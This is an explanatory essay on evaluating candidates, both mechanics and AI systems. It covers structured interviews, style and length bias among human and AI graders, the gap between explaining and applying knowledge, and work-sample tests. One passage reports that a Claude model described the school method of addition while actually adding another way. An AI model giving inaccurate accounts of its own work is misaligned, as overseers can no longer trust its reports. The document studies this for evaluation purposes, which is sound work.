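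In one study, people took a personality test twice, first as if applying for a job and then honestly. On two of the three scales, those who had raised their scores most as applicants got better ratings from their supervisors (.28 and .26). Perhaps they were good at working out what an employer wanted and then did it. They may also have been good at impressing supervisors, and the study can't separate these explanations. An employer shouldn't assume that everyone who exaggerates is a bad worker.

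Invented stories don't reliably succeed either. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, review one study in which applicants who made up experience got better results and another in which they got lower ratings. They also point out that impression management is part of some jobs. Restaurant servers and casino staff have a minute or two to seem competent and likeable, so an interviewer may be right to give them credit for charm. Charm doesn't help a mechanic keep a gearbox from overheating. The employer needs to decide before the interview whether the job requires charm. If it does, the interviewer should score it separately.

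### The parts of a structured interview

Levashina and colleagues list 15 features that make an interview more structured, seven about the questions and eight about the scoring. Across 104 interviews that researchers had described as structured, the average was about six features. Two employers can therefore both call their interviews structured even if those interviews have few features in common.

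The first is a job analysis. Before writing any questions, someone finds out what the job involves and what good workers do differently from bad ones. At the food-processing plant, this might mean asking supervisors to describe repairs that went unusually well or badly over the past year. If several gearboxes failed soon after a rebuild, the interview should include a question about that. Without a job analysis, interviewers tend to ask about whatever they think makes a good mechanic.

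Every applicant should get the same questions. If one talks about gearboxes and another about football, the interviewer can't compare them fairly. Small talk can undo some of the benefit of standard questions. Levashina and colleagues cite research in which impressions from the first few minutes of small talk were related to interview ratings and job offers. They suggest dropping it, or at least making it the same for everyone.

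Most structured questions ask either what the applicant did in a past situation or what they would do in an imagined one. Interviewers agree with each other about equally well on both kinds. Questions about the past seem mainly to measure experience, while questions about imagined situations seem to measure job knowledge or reasoning. Applicants also promote themselves more when talking about the past, since those questions more or less ask them to.

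Interviewers also need a scale that defines what a poor, middling or excellent answer contains. About a third of the interviews in the review didn't have one. Fixed questions alone may not be enough. In one experiment that Levashina and colleagues describe, structured questions reduced bias against overweight applicants, but the bias disappeared only when the scoring was structured too. Scoring each answer as the applicant gives it also makes a good first impression less likely to influence later scores.

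More than one person should score the answers, each before hearing what the others think. If two raters make different mistakes, their errors will partly cancel out, but not if the more senior rater has already said he liked the applicant. It may also help if one rater only observes the interview. Peck and Levashina found that impression management correlated .27 with interview ratings when the rater was the person the applicant was trying to impress, and .11 when the rater was an observer. The observer figure comes from only eight samples and is uncertain, but the plant could easily act on it by having a second person score a recording.

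Finally, the employer should limit follow-up questions. An interviewer who likes an applicant can follow a vague answer with "So you'd check the oil first?" and give him credit for saying yes, while one who dislikes him can move on. Dana and colleagues note that people tend to ask questions that confirm what they already believe. Banning follow-ups altogether would penalise nervous applicants, so a sensible compromise is to give every applicant the same single neutral prompt. Only 27% of the interviews in the review limited prompting at all.

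Structured interviews reduce the influence of applicants' charm on their ratings but don't eliminate it. In the 2009 meta-analysis, the correlation between what applicants say to impress interviewers and the ratings they get falls from .27 to .17 with more structure. For smiling, eye contact and other nonverbal behaviour, it falls from .40 to .30.

### Scoring a fluent answer and a clumsy one

Suppose the plant's job analysis shows that rebuilt gearboxes often fail within days. The interviewers ask every applicant: "You rebuilt a gearbox yesterday. This morning it is noisy and much too hot, and the line supervisor wants to keep it running until the end of the shift. What do you do?" They score the answer on this scale, using 2 and 4 for answers that fall in between.

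| Score | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | No specific check, or a decision to keep the gearbox running without one |
| 3 | Stops the machine and locks off its power, then checks at least one likely cause, such as the oil level |
| 5 | Everything in a 3, plus a second likely cause and a test run before handing the machine back |

The first applicant answers without hesitation: "For me, reliability is a mindset. I'd take ownership straight away, get the supervisor on board and work through it systematically, because you have to treat the root cause and not the symptom. In my experience, most downtime is really a communication problem." He scores 1 because he mentions neither stopping the machine nor anything he would check, though he sounds like someone who has thought about maintenance.

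The second says, "Well, you, uh, you stop it. Lock it off. Then the oil, because people put too much in, I've done that. If it's not the oil it's the, what's it called, the thing between the motor and the box, that's not straight. Then you run it a bit with nothing on it. See if it stays cool." He forgets the word "coupling" and admits to a mistake, but he scores 5 because his answer includes stopping the machine, locking off the power, two likely causes and a test of the repair.

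In free conversation, the first applicant might well have got the job. The scale prevents this because raters must look for particular actions in the answer, and his contains none. He may not have realised that the interviewers wanted details, so the neutral prompt "What would you check, and in what order?" gives him another chance. If he then gives a good list, the raters should give him full credit.

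Applicants get points only for answers that the scale's writer thought of. A mechanic might suggest comparing the noise with that of an identical gearbox on the next line, which is a good idea but gets no points on this scale. Raters should write such answers down so that the plant can revise the scale before the next round of hiring. If they award extra points on the spot, they are scoring by impression again. A high score also shows only that the applicant can say what to do.

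### How style sways people who judge AI answers

People who judge AI systems by reading their answers have the same problem as the plant's interviewers. A language model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, and readers often take length and confidence as signs of quality.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They varied the answers' wording and length. Some began "I am sure" and others "I am not sure". For one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. Some answers came with no explanation.

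People trusted confident answers and longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, people who had read long explanations would rate the right answer higher about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had read no explanation and 50% for guessing. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, so there is little reason to think readers have become better at judging answers.

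Explanations can sometimes help readers, though. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an argument that it was correct. The argument raised the share of answers people accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%. Acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%, and acceptance of wrong ones only from about 54% to 57%. This difference suggests that the arguments were somewhat informative, although Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing.

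Another group saw arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Of the groups shown written arguments, only this one rejected more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. With 25 people in each group, differences of this size could be partly luck. But asking for the case against an answer takes almost no effort, and an evaluator who must rely on non-expert readers should probably do it.

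Style also affects public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe how they separated the effect of style from the rest. In its simplest form, their method estimates the chance that model A beats model B as

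1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *gz*))

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, *z* is the difference in length between their answers divided by the combined length, and *g* measures how much voters favour length. An answer of 520 words against one of 500 gives a *z* of only .02, while 40 words against 20 gives .33. Fitting the formula to all the votes at once yields a strength for each model with the effect of length taken out. Li and colleagues did the same for headings, bold type and lists.

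In the new ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet now tied for first place on difficult requests. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues), a 2025 update, added emojis and tone to the analysis. Length still had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of headings, the next strongest formatting feature. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and emojis made almost no difference.

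These adjustments can remove too much. A long answer to a reasoning problem may win because it includes a step that the short one skipped, and the formula would attribute some of that win to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to measure the effects of length and formatting in randomised trials. A competing leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for length and formatting, as well as for how long answers take to load. An evaluator choosing a model from such a ranking should look at both the adjusted and unadjusted versions. If a model does well only in the unadjusted version, voters may mainly have liked its style.

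### Automated graders have tastes too

Reading thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a language model to grade them. Whether this reduces the influence of style depends on the grader and the kind of style.

Formatting is the clearest case. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. GPT-4o, the fifth model, chose it 53% of the time. Replacing the human readers with any of the other four models would have increased the bias toward formatting.

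The evidence on length is harder to interpret. Soumik found that when one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favored the padded version, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no relationship between length and verdict for any of them. But they used a single set of grading instructions and ordinary answers, which differ in much more than length, so a grader that showed no length bias in their test could still favor deliberately padded answers.

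Fake authority seems to mislead AI judges more than confidence does. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of right and wrong answers. When the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right one 99% of the time. When the wrong answer cited invented research, its accuracy fell to 79%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, fell to 51%, about chance. Both sets of answers came from the same collection of questions, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop.

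*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports almost the opposite. When adding a made-up citation changed a grader's verdict, the change went against the answer with the citation 89% of the time. For emotional language, the figure was 97%. Gemma 4 26B was a grader in this study too, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement between the studies. The way the researchers wrote the fake citations may matter a great deal. In both studies, something other than correctness changed the verdict.

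Some remedies are simple. Yin and colleagues warned the graders in advance about unsupported appeals to authority, which raised Claude's accuracy from 79% to 91% and Gemma's from 51% to 75%. Soumik combined a scoring scale with step-by-step reasoning and ran each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. If the two results disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human graders rose by 11.5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but people have stylistic preferences too, so a model can agree with them and still be wrong.

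The answer keys that evaluators use to check graders can be wrong in this way too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a simple yes-or-no question where the key gave a correct "no" a score of 2 and a long, irrelevant answer a 4, so a grader that scored the two answers correctly would have been marked down.

A consistent grader can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time they graded the same answers, yet both clearly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time. An evaluator who checked only whether the verdicts were repeatable would have rated both graders highly and missed this bias.

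### What carries over to AI systems

Most parts of the structured interview work for AI systems, and some work better than they do for people. The firm with the customer database can give every model exactly the same task, in a fresh session and with the same tools. It can also repeat the task 20 times to see how much the answers vary, which applicants would not accept. The job analysis matters as much as it does in hiring people, because the firm has to work out which mistakes would lose customer records.

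Free conversation is as risky with a model as with an applicant. Someone who chats with a model for an afternoon will form a strong impression of it, but Dana and colleagues' interviewers formed strong impressions even of people who were answering at random. Improvised follow-up questions are a particular problem. An evaluator who asks "Are you sure that keeps the old order numbers?" has told the model where to look for the mistake. A fixed prompt such as "Check your answer and correct any errors" gives every model the same help.

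Defined scales carry over too, provided that they score correctness separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that graders preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made automated graders better, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. This may be because a separate accuracy score doesn't help a crowd worker who doesn't know the right answer. For the database task, the scale should therefore name things that a grader can check, such as whether the plan makes a backup and compares the number of records before and after. If the system will talk to customers, its tone is part of the job and can have a separate score, as with the restaurant server.

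Graders should not know which system wrote an answer, and the evaluator can automatically remove headings and bold type before graders see it. This kind of blinding is hard with people because interviewers see and hear them. Having another model rewrite all the answers in one plain style would hide more differences between systems, but that model might correct a mistake or introduce one, so someone would need to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

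Adding separate graders helps when their errors differ. But four of Soumik's five graders, from three different companies, preferred formatted answers, so averaging their scores would not have removed that preference. A better panel would include at least one person who knows the subject and, where possible, a check that doesn't depend on reading, such as running the code.

Interview questions about past behaviour don't carry over to AI systems. If an evaluator asks a model about a time when a database migration went wrong, the model may write a convincing story, but it has no work history to recount, so the story is evidence only that it can write one. A human candidate can lie too, but the candidate had a real job, and the employer can call someone who was there. The nearest substitute for an AI system is the record of its earlier deployments, if the vendor will show it.

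Graders can still score answers to questions about imagined situations, but the scores may not separate the candidates. Among people, such questions mainly measure job knowledge or reasoning, and today's leading models were trained on a great deal of text about databases. If the firm asks five models how to reorganise its customer records, all five may mention the backup and the record count and score 5, and the firm still won't know which of them would make the backup.

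## Asking for explanations: does explaining well predict doing well?

If all five models explain correctly how to reorganise the customer database, the firm might conclude that all five could do it. Employers reason this way about people with some success, since written tests of job knowledge are among the better predictors of job performance. The inference works only if candidates who explain a task well also tend to do it well. Some of the most direct evidence on people comes from programming courses, where an examiner can ask the same student to explain one piece of code and write another.

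### Students who explain code and write it

Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exam papers of 38 students who had just finished a first semester of Java. In one question, the students had to explain in plain English what some code did. In others, they had to write short programs or trace a loop by working out what value it would produce. The average marks were 40% for explaining, 37% for writing and 48% for tracing loops. Students who explained or traced code well tended to write it well too.

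A good explanation in this research gives the purpose of the code. For example, one student might correctly report that some code sets a counter to zero, goes through a list of numbers and adds one to the counter for each negative number. Another might say that it counts the negative numbers. Earlier work in the same project found that students who did well on other tasks were more likely to give the second kind of answer, and that lecturers almost always did.

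It is harder to say how closely explaining code and writing code are linked. *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that explaining accounted for 7% of the variation in the 2008 students' writing marks and tracing for 15%, but that the two together accounted for 46%. If the first two figures came from ordinary correlations, the students' tracing and explaining marks would have to be either strongly negatively correlated or almost perfectly correlated, and neither is likely. More probably, each figure is what one skill adds once the other is known. Explaining alone would then account for 31% (46 minus 15), a correlation of about .56, and the better explainer of two students would be the better code writer about 69% of the time. But with only 38 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from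 about .3 to .75.

Later studies mostly agree that there is a link. Fowler and colleagues describe several with similar results, including one in a different programming language, although one team found that the results depended heavily on the choice of questions. *'explain in plain english' questions revisited* (2014) reports a strong correlation among students on a second programming course, who had to explain more difficult code. Fowler and colleagues also studied more than 600 students on a Python course. Lopez and colleagues had suggested an order of skills in which tracing and explaining come before writing. That order was not among the models that best fitted the new data, though similar orders were. Fowler and colleagues also concluded that correlations from a single exam can't show which skill students should learn first.

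An employer only needs the correlation, but the kind of question that produced it matters. The students were explaining code in front of them, which is harder than remembering a definition. On the 2008 exam, they scored 75% on matching programming terms to definitions, about twice their average for writing programs. This research gives much more support to asking a programmer what a particular piece of code does than to asking what a loop is.

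### Why a few questions can be enough for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why such questions work for people but may not work for language models. They start from the fact that nobody can check a person's understanding completely. Someone who understands haiku (poems with three lines of five, seven and five syllables) should be able to recognise or write any number of them, but a teacher only has time to look at a few.

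They argue that a few questions are enough because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will write eight every time, and one question about the syllable count will expose the mistake. Exam writers look for questions like this, which people can answer correctly only if they have understood the idea.

But such questions rule out only the misunderstandings people have. A language model might give the correct syllable count and then write middle lines of six, eight or nine syllables. It would pass the teacher's question without the understanding the question was meant to detect. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

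They also state the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a rule *f* that marks every example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if *f*\* is the only interpretation in *H* that gives the right answer to every question in *S*, and no smaller set of questions would do. A person who gets all of *S* right must therefore have understood the concept. The same holds for a model if its interpretation is in *H*. If it isn't, the model can agree with *f*\* on all of *S* and disagree elsewhere.

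The logic is sound, but the premise about people is too strong. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without much understanding. The Java students' good marks for definitions and poor marks for writing programs suggest that this is a fair point. But the argument needs only a weaker premise, that a person's explanation is better evidence of what the person can do than a model's explanation is of what the model can do. Testing that would require data on both people and models, and Mancoridis and colleagues tested only models.

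### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, all now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They asked each model to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. For each correctly defined concept, they counted how often the model then failed to use it.

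| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | .55 | about 27% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that contains the word "gravity" | .40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | .40 | 40% |

Models did best at classifying, even though its reported error rate is the highest of the three. A model that guessed on the yes-or-no classifying questions would be wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing equal 1. The paper describes this rescaling only for classifying, and the standard errors it reports for the other two tasks are the size one would expect from undoubled rates. The forum critic, who suspects the researchers of wanting bigger numbers, therefore should not have halved all three rates. Models did fail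 40% of the time when they had to produce or change an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generating examples, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62% wrong.

Some of these failures may have little to do with understanding the concept. One task was to construct a game whose equilibrium has a player choose the first action with a given probability. Plenty of economics students could define that equilibrium and still get the numbers wrong. In another task, psychologists decided by majority vote whether posts from the subreddit "Am I Overreacting" showed particular biases. A model that disagreed with two out of three psychologists about a stranger's motives may not have misunderstood anything. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't set people the same tasks, which is probably the study's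 main weakness. The forum critic also wishes for a comparison with people, but guesses that they would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition alone was too easy a test. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before counting it as passing. This made only a modest difference to how often the model then got ten more questions right. But a model that is right 95% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, so the simulation is a poor measure of how much the extra questions helped.

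No one seems to have published a rerun on newer models. Today's leading models would probably make far fewer mistakes with haiku and rhyme, so the 2025 failure rates shouldn't be quoted as current. The questions and data are public, so an evaluator could repeat the test on any model they were considering.

### How much a correct definition tells the evaluator

Explanations can help an employer choose between candidates if those who explain something correctly are more likely to do it correctly than those who don't. This can be true even when candidates as a group are better at explaining than at doing. The Java students did much better on definitions than on programs, but if the ones who knew the definitions also wrote the best programs, an employer could still use the definitions to choose.

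The 2025 study can hardly show whether a correct definition predicts success, because only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. But it does set a limit on how useful the definitions could have been. When the definition was right, the models generated a correct example 60% of the time. If they had failed every time the definition was wrong, which is the most favourable case for using definitions as a screen, the success rate across all concepts would be about 57%. Learning that a definition was correct could therefore raise an evaluator's estimate of success from 57% to 60% at most. For the student programmers, assuming a correlation of .56, learning that someone was in the top half at explaining code raises the chance that they are in the top half at writing it from 50% to 69%.

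Asking for definitions doesn't help an evaluator compare models when every model gets them right, just as a certificate doesn't help an employer choose when every applicant has one. This would be true even if models misunderstood things in exactly the ways people do, so an evaluator can stop asking for definitions without settling whether a model really understands haiku. The argument that models misunderstand things in ways people don't matters more for harder questions, which some models would get wrong. Harder knowledge questions usually separate good workers from bad ones, but an evaluator would have to check that they also separate good models from bad ones.

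### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

A newer study measures the gap in *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and to use that to predict what they will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) compared how often three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B) recognised a mental state with how often they applied it.

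The clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories. For example, a shopper might carry a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. The model then answers three questions, each with two possible answers: whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. Llama got 99.4% of the knowledge questions right, but only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour and reasonableness.

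Guessing would have scored 50%, so Llama wasn't simply failing to apply its knowledge. Always choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 72.5% of the time. Saxena and colleagues found that some wrong predictions followed the facts of the story instead of what the character knew. In the milk story, that would mean predicting that the shopper will complain about something she hasn't noticed. A well-chosen question can expose a regular mistake like this, but asking what the shopper knows doesn't, even though it would seem a natural question to ask people.

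The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models on SimpleToM, but it was much smaller on other tests. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters, it was between −1 and 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows people's mental states as they change, Qwen was 7.3 points better at the applied questions than at the recognition questions. SimpleToM deserves the most weight because its three questions are all about the same character and fact. OpenToM's recognition questions are about attitudes and its applied questions are about beliefs, so a small gap there could just mean that the two sets happened to be about equally difficult. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a gap measured on one test holds for another.

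Reminding Llama of the character's mental state in the prompt recovered part of the loss, raising its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. A brief round of extra training on related questions raised it to 69.7%. Saxena and colleagues see this as evidence that some of the failures happen because the model doesn't use knowledge it has, though they accept that it doesn't prove the knowledge was there from the start. Also, 63.2% is not very good on two-option questions, where guessing would score about 50%. Giving Llama worked examples instead improved its predictions of behaviour but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

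On DynToM, Llama reached only 22.0% overall and GPT-oss 14.5%, even with a table of every character's mental states. Guessing among the seven or eight options would score about 13%. Reminders can't help much if the models struggle to work out what follows from them. Saxena and colleagues tested no leading models, and they say it is an open question whether the gap persists in larger ones.

### How one system can explain something and fail to do it

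Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, try to explain why this happens. They reviewed research that traces the calculations inside language models, and concluded that an answer typically comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some reliable and others crude shortcuts. People tend to assume instead that explaining, doing and spotting mistakes all draw on one underlying grasp of the subject. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury without a foreman, whose jurors vary in competence but must return a single verdict.

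One of their examples is how an older Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of mechanisms estimated that the answer was around 92, while another worked out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school: add the units, carry the one and add the tens. That is a good explanation of addition, but the model had added the numbers another way. If separate mechanisms produce the explanation and the sum, a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

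Queloz and Beckmann also reinterpret a case from the 2025 study. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by matching "out" with "soft", and when asked, correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues see this as an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model did have relevant knowledge, since it could state the rule and recognise the mistake, but that this knowledge didn't control what it wrote.

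An evaluator who sees only the bad poem can't tell what went wrong. The model may have had no reliable way of finding rhymes, or it may have had one but not used it, used it wrongly, or had other mechanisms override it. Researchers have found examples of several of these failures. One small model, trained to predict taxi routes through Manhattan, contained an accurate street map but lost its place on the map during long detours. Another had a mechanism that correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid, but the model was still more likely to reject valid arguments with absurd premises. In a third case, models failed to balance brackets until researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, which raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

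The obvious objection is that human abilities can be disconnected from one another too. Psychologists have long described the mind as a collection of separate processes. People who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often find they know only parts of it when asked to explain it. Saxena and colleagues mention research on people with certain clinical conditions who can say what someone else believes but have trouble predicting what that person will do.

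Queloz and Beckmann accept all this, but reply that the different abilities occur together in people reliably enough for employers and teachers to treat them as one, partly because people coordinate what they know by writing things down and checking whether the pieces fit. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that people and models differ only in degree. On the estimate for the Java students, the better explainer was the worse programmer in almost a third of pairs of students. None of these studies tested people and models on the same pairs of tasks, so they can't show how much weaker the link between these abilities is in models.

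The difference may also be shrinking. Queloz and Beckmann point to research on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models they were built from could already plan and check, but could not reliably control when to do so. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example of a concept and then judge, in a separate session, whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

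A more consistent model isn't necessarily more competent, though. DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of the generating tasks wrong, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length and was less consistent. R1 was slightly better than V3 at classifying examples and worse at editing them. An evaluator who checks whether a model's judgments are consistent with its own work will catch some mistakes, but may pass a model that is wrong in the same way every time.

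### When systems do better than they explain

A screen based on explanations can also reject good systems. In *TempoBench*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete rules of a simple machine and a series of inputs. They asked the models to work out what the machine would do at each step, and then which inputs had been necessary for a particular result. DeepSeek-R1 got 96% of the steps right when predicting the machine's behaviour, but only 32% when identifying the necessary inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, scored 83% on the first task and 33% on the second, counting only steps at which some input mattered.

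One of their examples is a program that manages proposed changes to software. On the first day, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the program moves the change to review. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves, and the program puts the change on hold. The failed tests didn't cause the hold, though they seem to explain it. A change already in review has only one possible next step, so the program would have put it on hold whatever happened that day. Over 94% of the models' mistakes on the second task involved naming inputs that weren't needed.

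Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so these figures may somewhat understate the models' ability. The gap also doesn't look permanent, since much smaller models closed a large part of it after training on similar problems. But until a developer does that training, an evaluator who asks such a model why something happened may get a poor answer, even if the model can carry out the procedure almost perfectly.

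Models can also be worse at judging their own work than at doing it. In one of the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, a Claude model wrote a question about how two people were related if one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but when asked in a separate session whether that answer was right, it answered no. Researchers noticed this pattern some years ago. In Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Nouha Dziri contrasts such models with people, for whom "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text."

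That contrast is probably too sharp, since many people speak their first language perfectly without being able to state its grammar. A mechanic may likewise hear that a bearing is failing and have no idea how he knows. An employer can overlook that if the job is to replace bearings, but not if it is to train apprentices. With AI systems too, how much an explanation should count depends on the work. If the firm wants a model to follow a fixed procedure for moving customer records, a weak answer about causes may not matter. If it wants the model to find out why records went missing last month, the firm should test directly whether the model can identify causes.

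### Measuring the gap in a candidate system

An evaluator can measure the explanation–application gap by asking for an explanation and an application of the same rule. Suppose the firm lists 50 rules that a reorganised database must follow, for example that when two records for the same customer are merged, the new record keeps the orders from both. For each rule, it asks a model to explain what should happen, and separately gives it a few records to merge. The results might look like this:

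| | Applied correctly | Applied incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Explained correctly | 38 | 10 |
| Explained incorrectly | 1 | 1 |

The model explained 48 rules correctly (96%) and applied 39 (78%), a gap of 18 percentage points. Its explanations barely helped predict which rules it would apply, since it applied 79% of the rules it had explained correctly and 78% of all the rules. If the firm had asked only for explanations, it would have missed 10 of the 11 failures. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately because their average, 87%, would hide most of the problem.

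The firm should ask for the explanation and the application in separate sessions. In a shared session, the model's explanation of a rule is still in its context when it starts the task, and could help it as the reminder that raised Llama's accuracy from 28.9% to 63.2% did. The test would then understate the gap between explaining and applying in actual use, unless the finished system will also explain each rule before applying it.

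Explanation questions should also resemble the ones that worked for the Java students. The firm could show the model an unfamiliar script from the firm's systems and ask what the script does and which records it would change, rather than asking what a database backup is. A model is less likely to have learned the answer from a textbook, and some candidates may get it wrong, so the question might tell them apart. Such questions may not predict a model's coding as well as they predict a student's, but the firm can check by comparing the answers with the task results.

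Once the firm has tested the application, it needs the explanations mainly to work out what to do about the failures. For the ten rules that the model explained correctly but broke, the firm could add a reminder to the model's instructions and run the tasks again. If that fixes seven of them, the firm should keep the reminder in the system it deploys and rerun all 50 tasks, since Llama got worse at one kind of question when worked examples made it better at another. The remaining three rules need another solution, such as a program that checks every merge or a person who does those merges by hand.

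## Giving the candidate a piece of the real work

The firm was already giving a small work-sample test when it asked a model to merge a few customer records. Most of the effort in building a larger test goes into making the tasks representative of the job, and the steps are nearly the same for a mechanic and an AI system.

### Building the test

The employer starts with a job analysis, which should list the job's tasks, how often each one comes up, and what happens when someone does it badly. An interview requires less detail, because the analysis only has to suggest good questions. The food-processing plant can get most of the list from a year of repair records and then ask its mechanics what the records leave out. For common occupations, an employer can begin with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of what people do in different jobs.

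Newer kinds of work may have no such list. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* provides one for AI companies' research. It groups more than sixty tasks into six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI automates. The researchers drew on published literature and brainstorming, and sensibly asked readers to report mistakes and gaps, since people who brainstorm about a job tend to forget its dull parts.

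The employer then chooses tasks by both frequency and importance. Suppose the firm with the customer database finds four main tasks:

| Task | Times a year | Cost of one failure | Yearly cost if all failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a customer's address | 20,000 | $2 | $40,000 |
| Merge duplicate records | 3,000 | $150 | $450,000 |
| Change the structure of a table | 12 | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Restore the database from a backup | 1 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

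If the firm chose tasks by frequency alone, it would test almost nothing but address corrections, which matter least. The firm will have to guess how much harm a failure at each task would do, but even rough guesses show that restoring a backup belongs in the test. The firm might set 5 address corrections, 15 merges, 10 structural changes and 10 restores, and report the four results separately, since a system that fails at restores could still take over the merges.

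People who build AI benchmarks disagree about this choice too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. Anyone who uses a published benchmark relies on its makers' job analysis, which may not fit their own work. GDPx's choice of fields makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but an estate agency would learn little from it.

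Evaluators may also be tempted to make the tasks harder than the job. The tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, went through several rounds of review in which language models helped make them harder. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* cautions that nobody knows how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. Harder tasks can separate candidates who would all pass the easy ones, but the scores then measure performance on unusually hard work.

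Candidates should get the materials and tools they would have on the job. The plant can use a worn gearbox from its own production line. The firm should use a copy of its real database, disconnected from its live systems, with the misspelt names and half-empty fields left in. APEX-Agents similarly includes many files and applications unrelated to the task, so the model has to find the right ones, as a new employee would.

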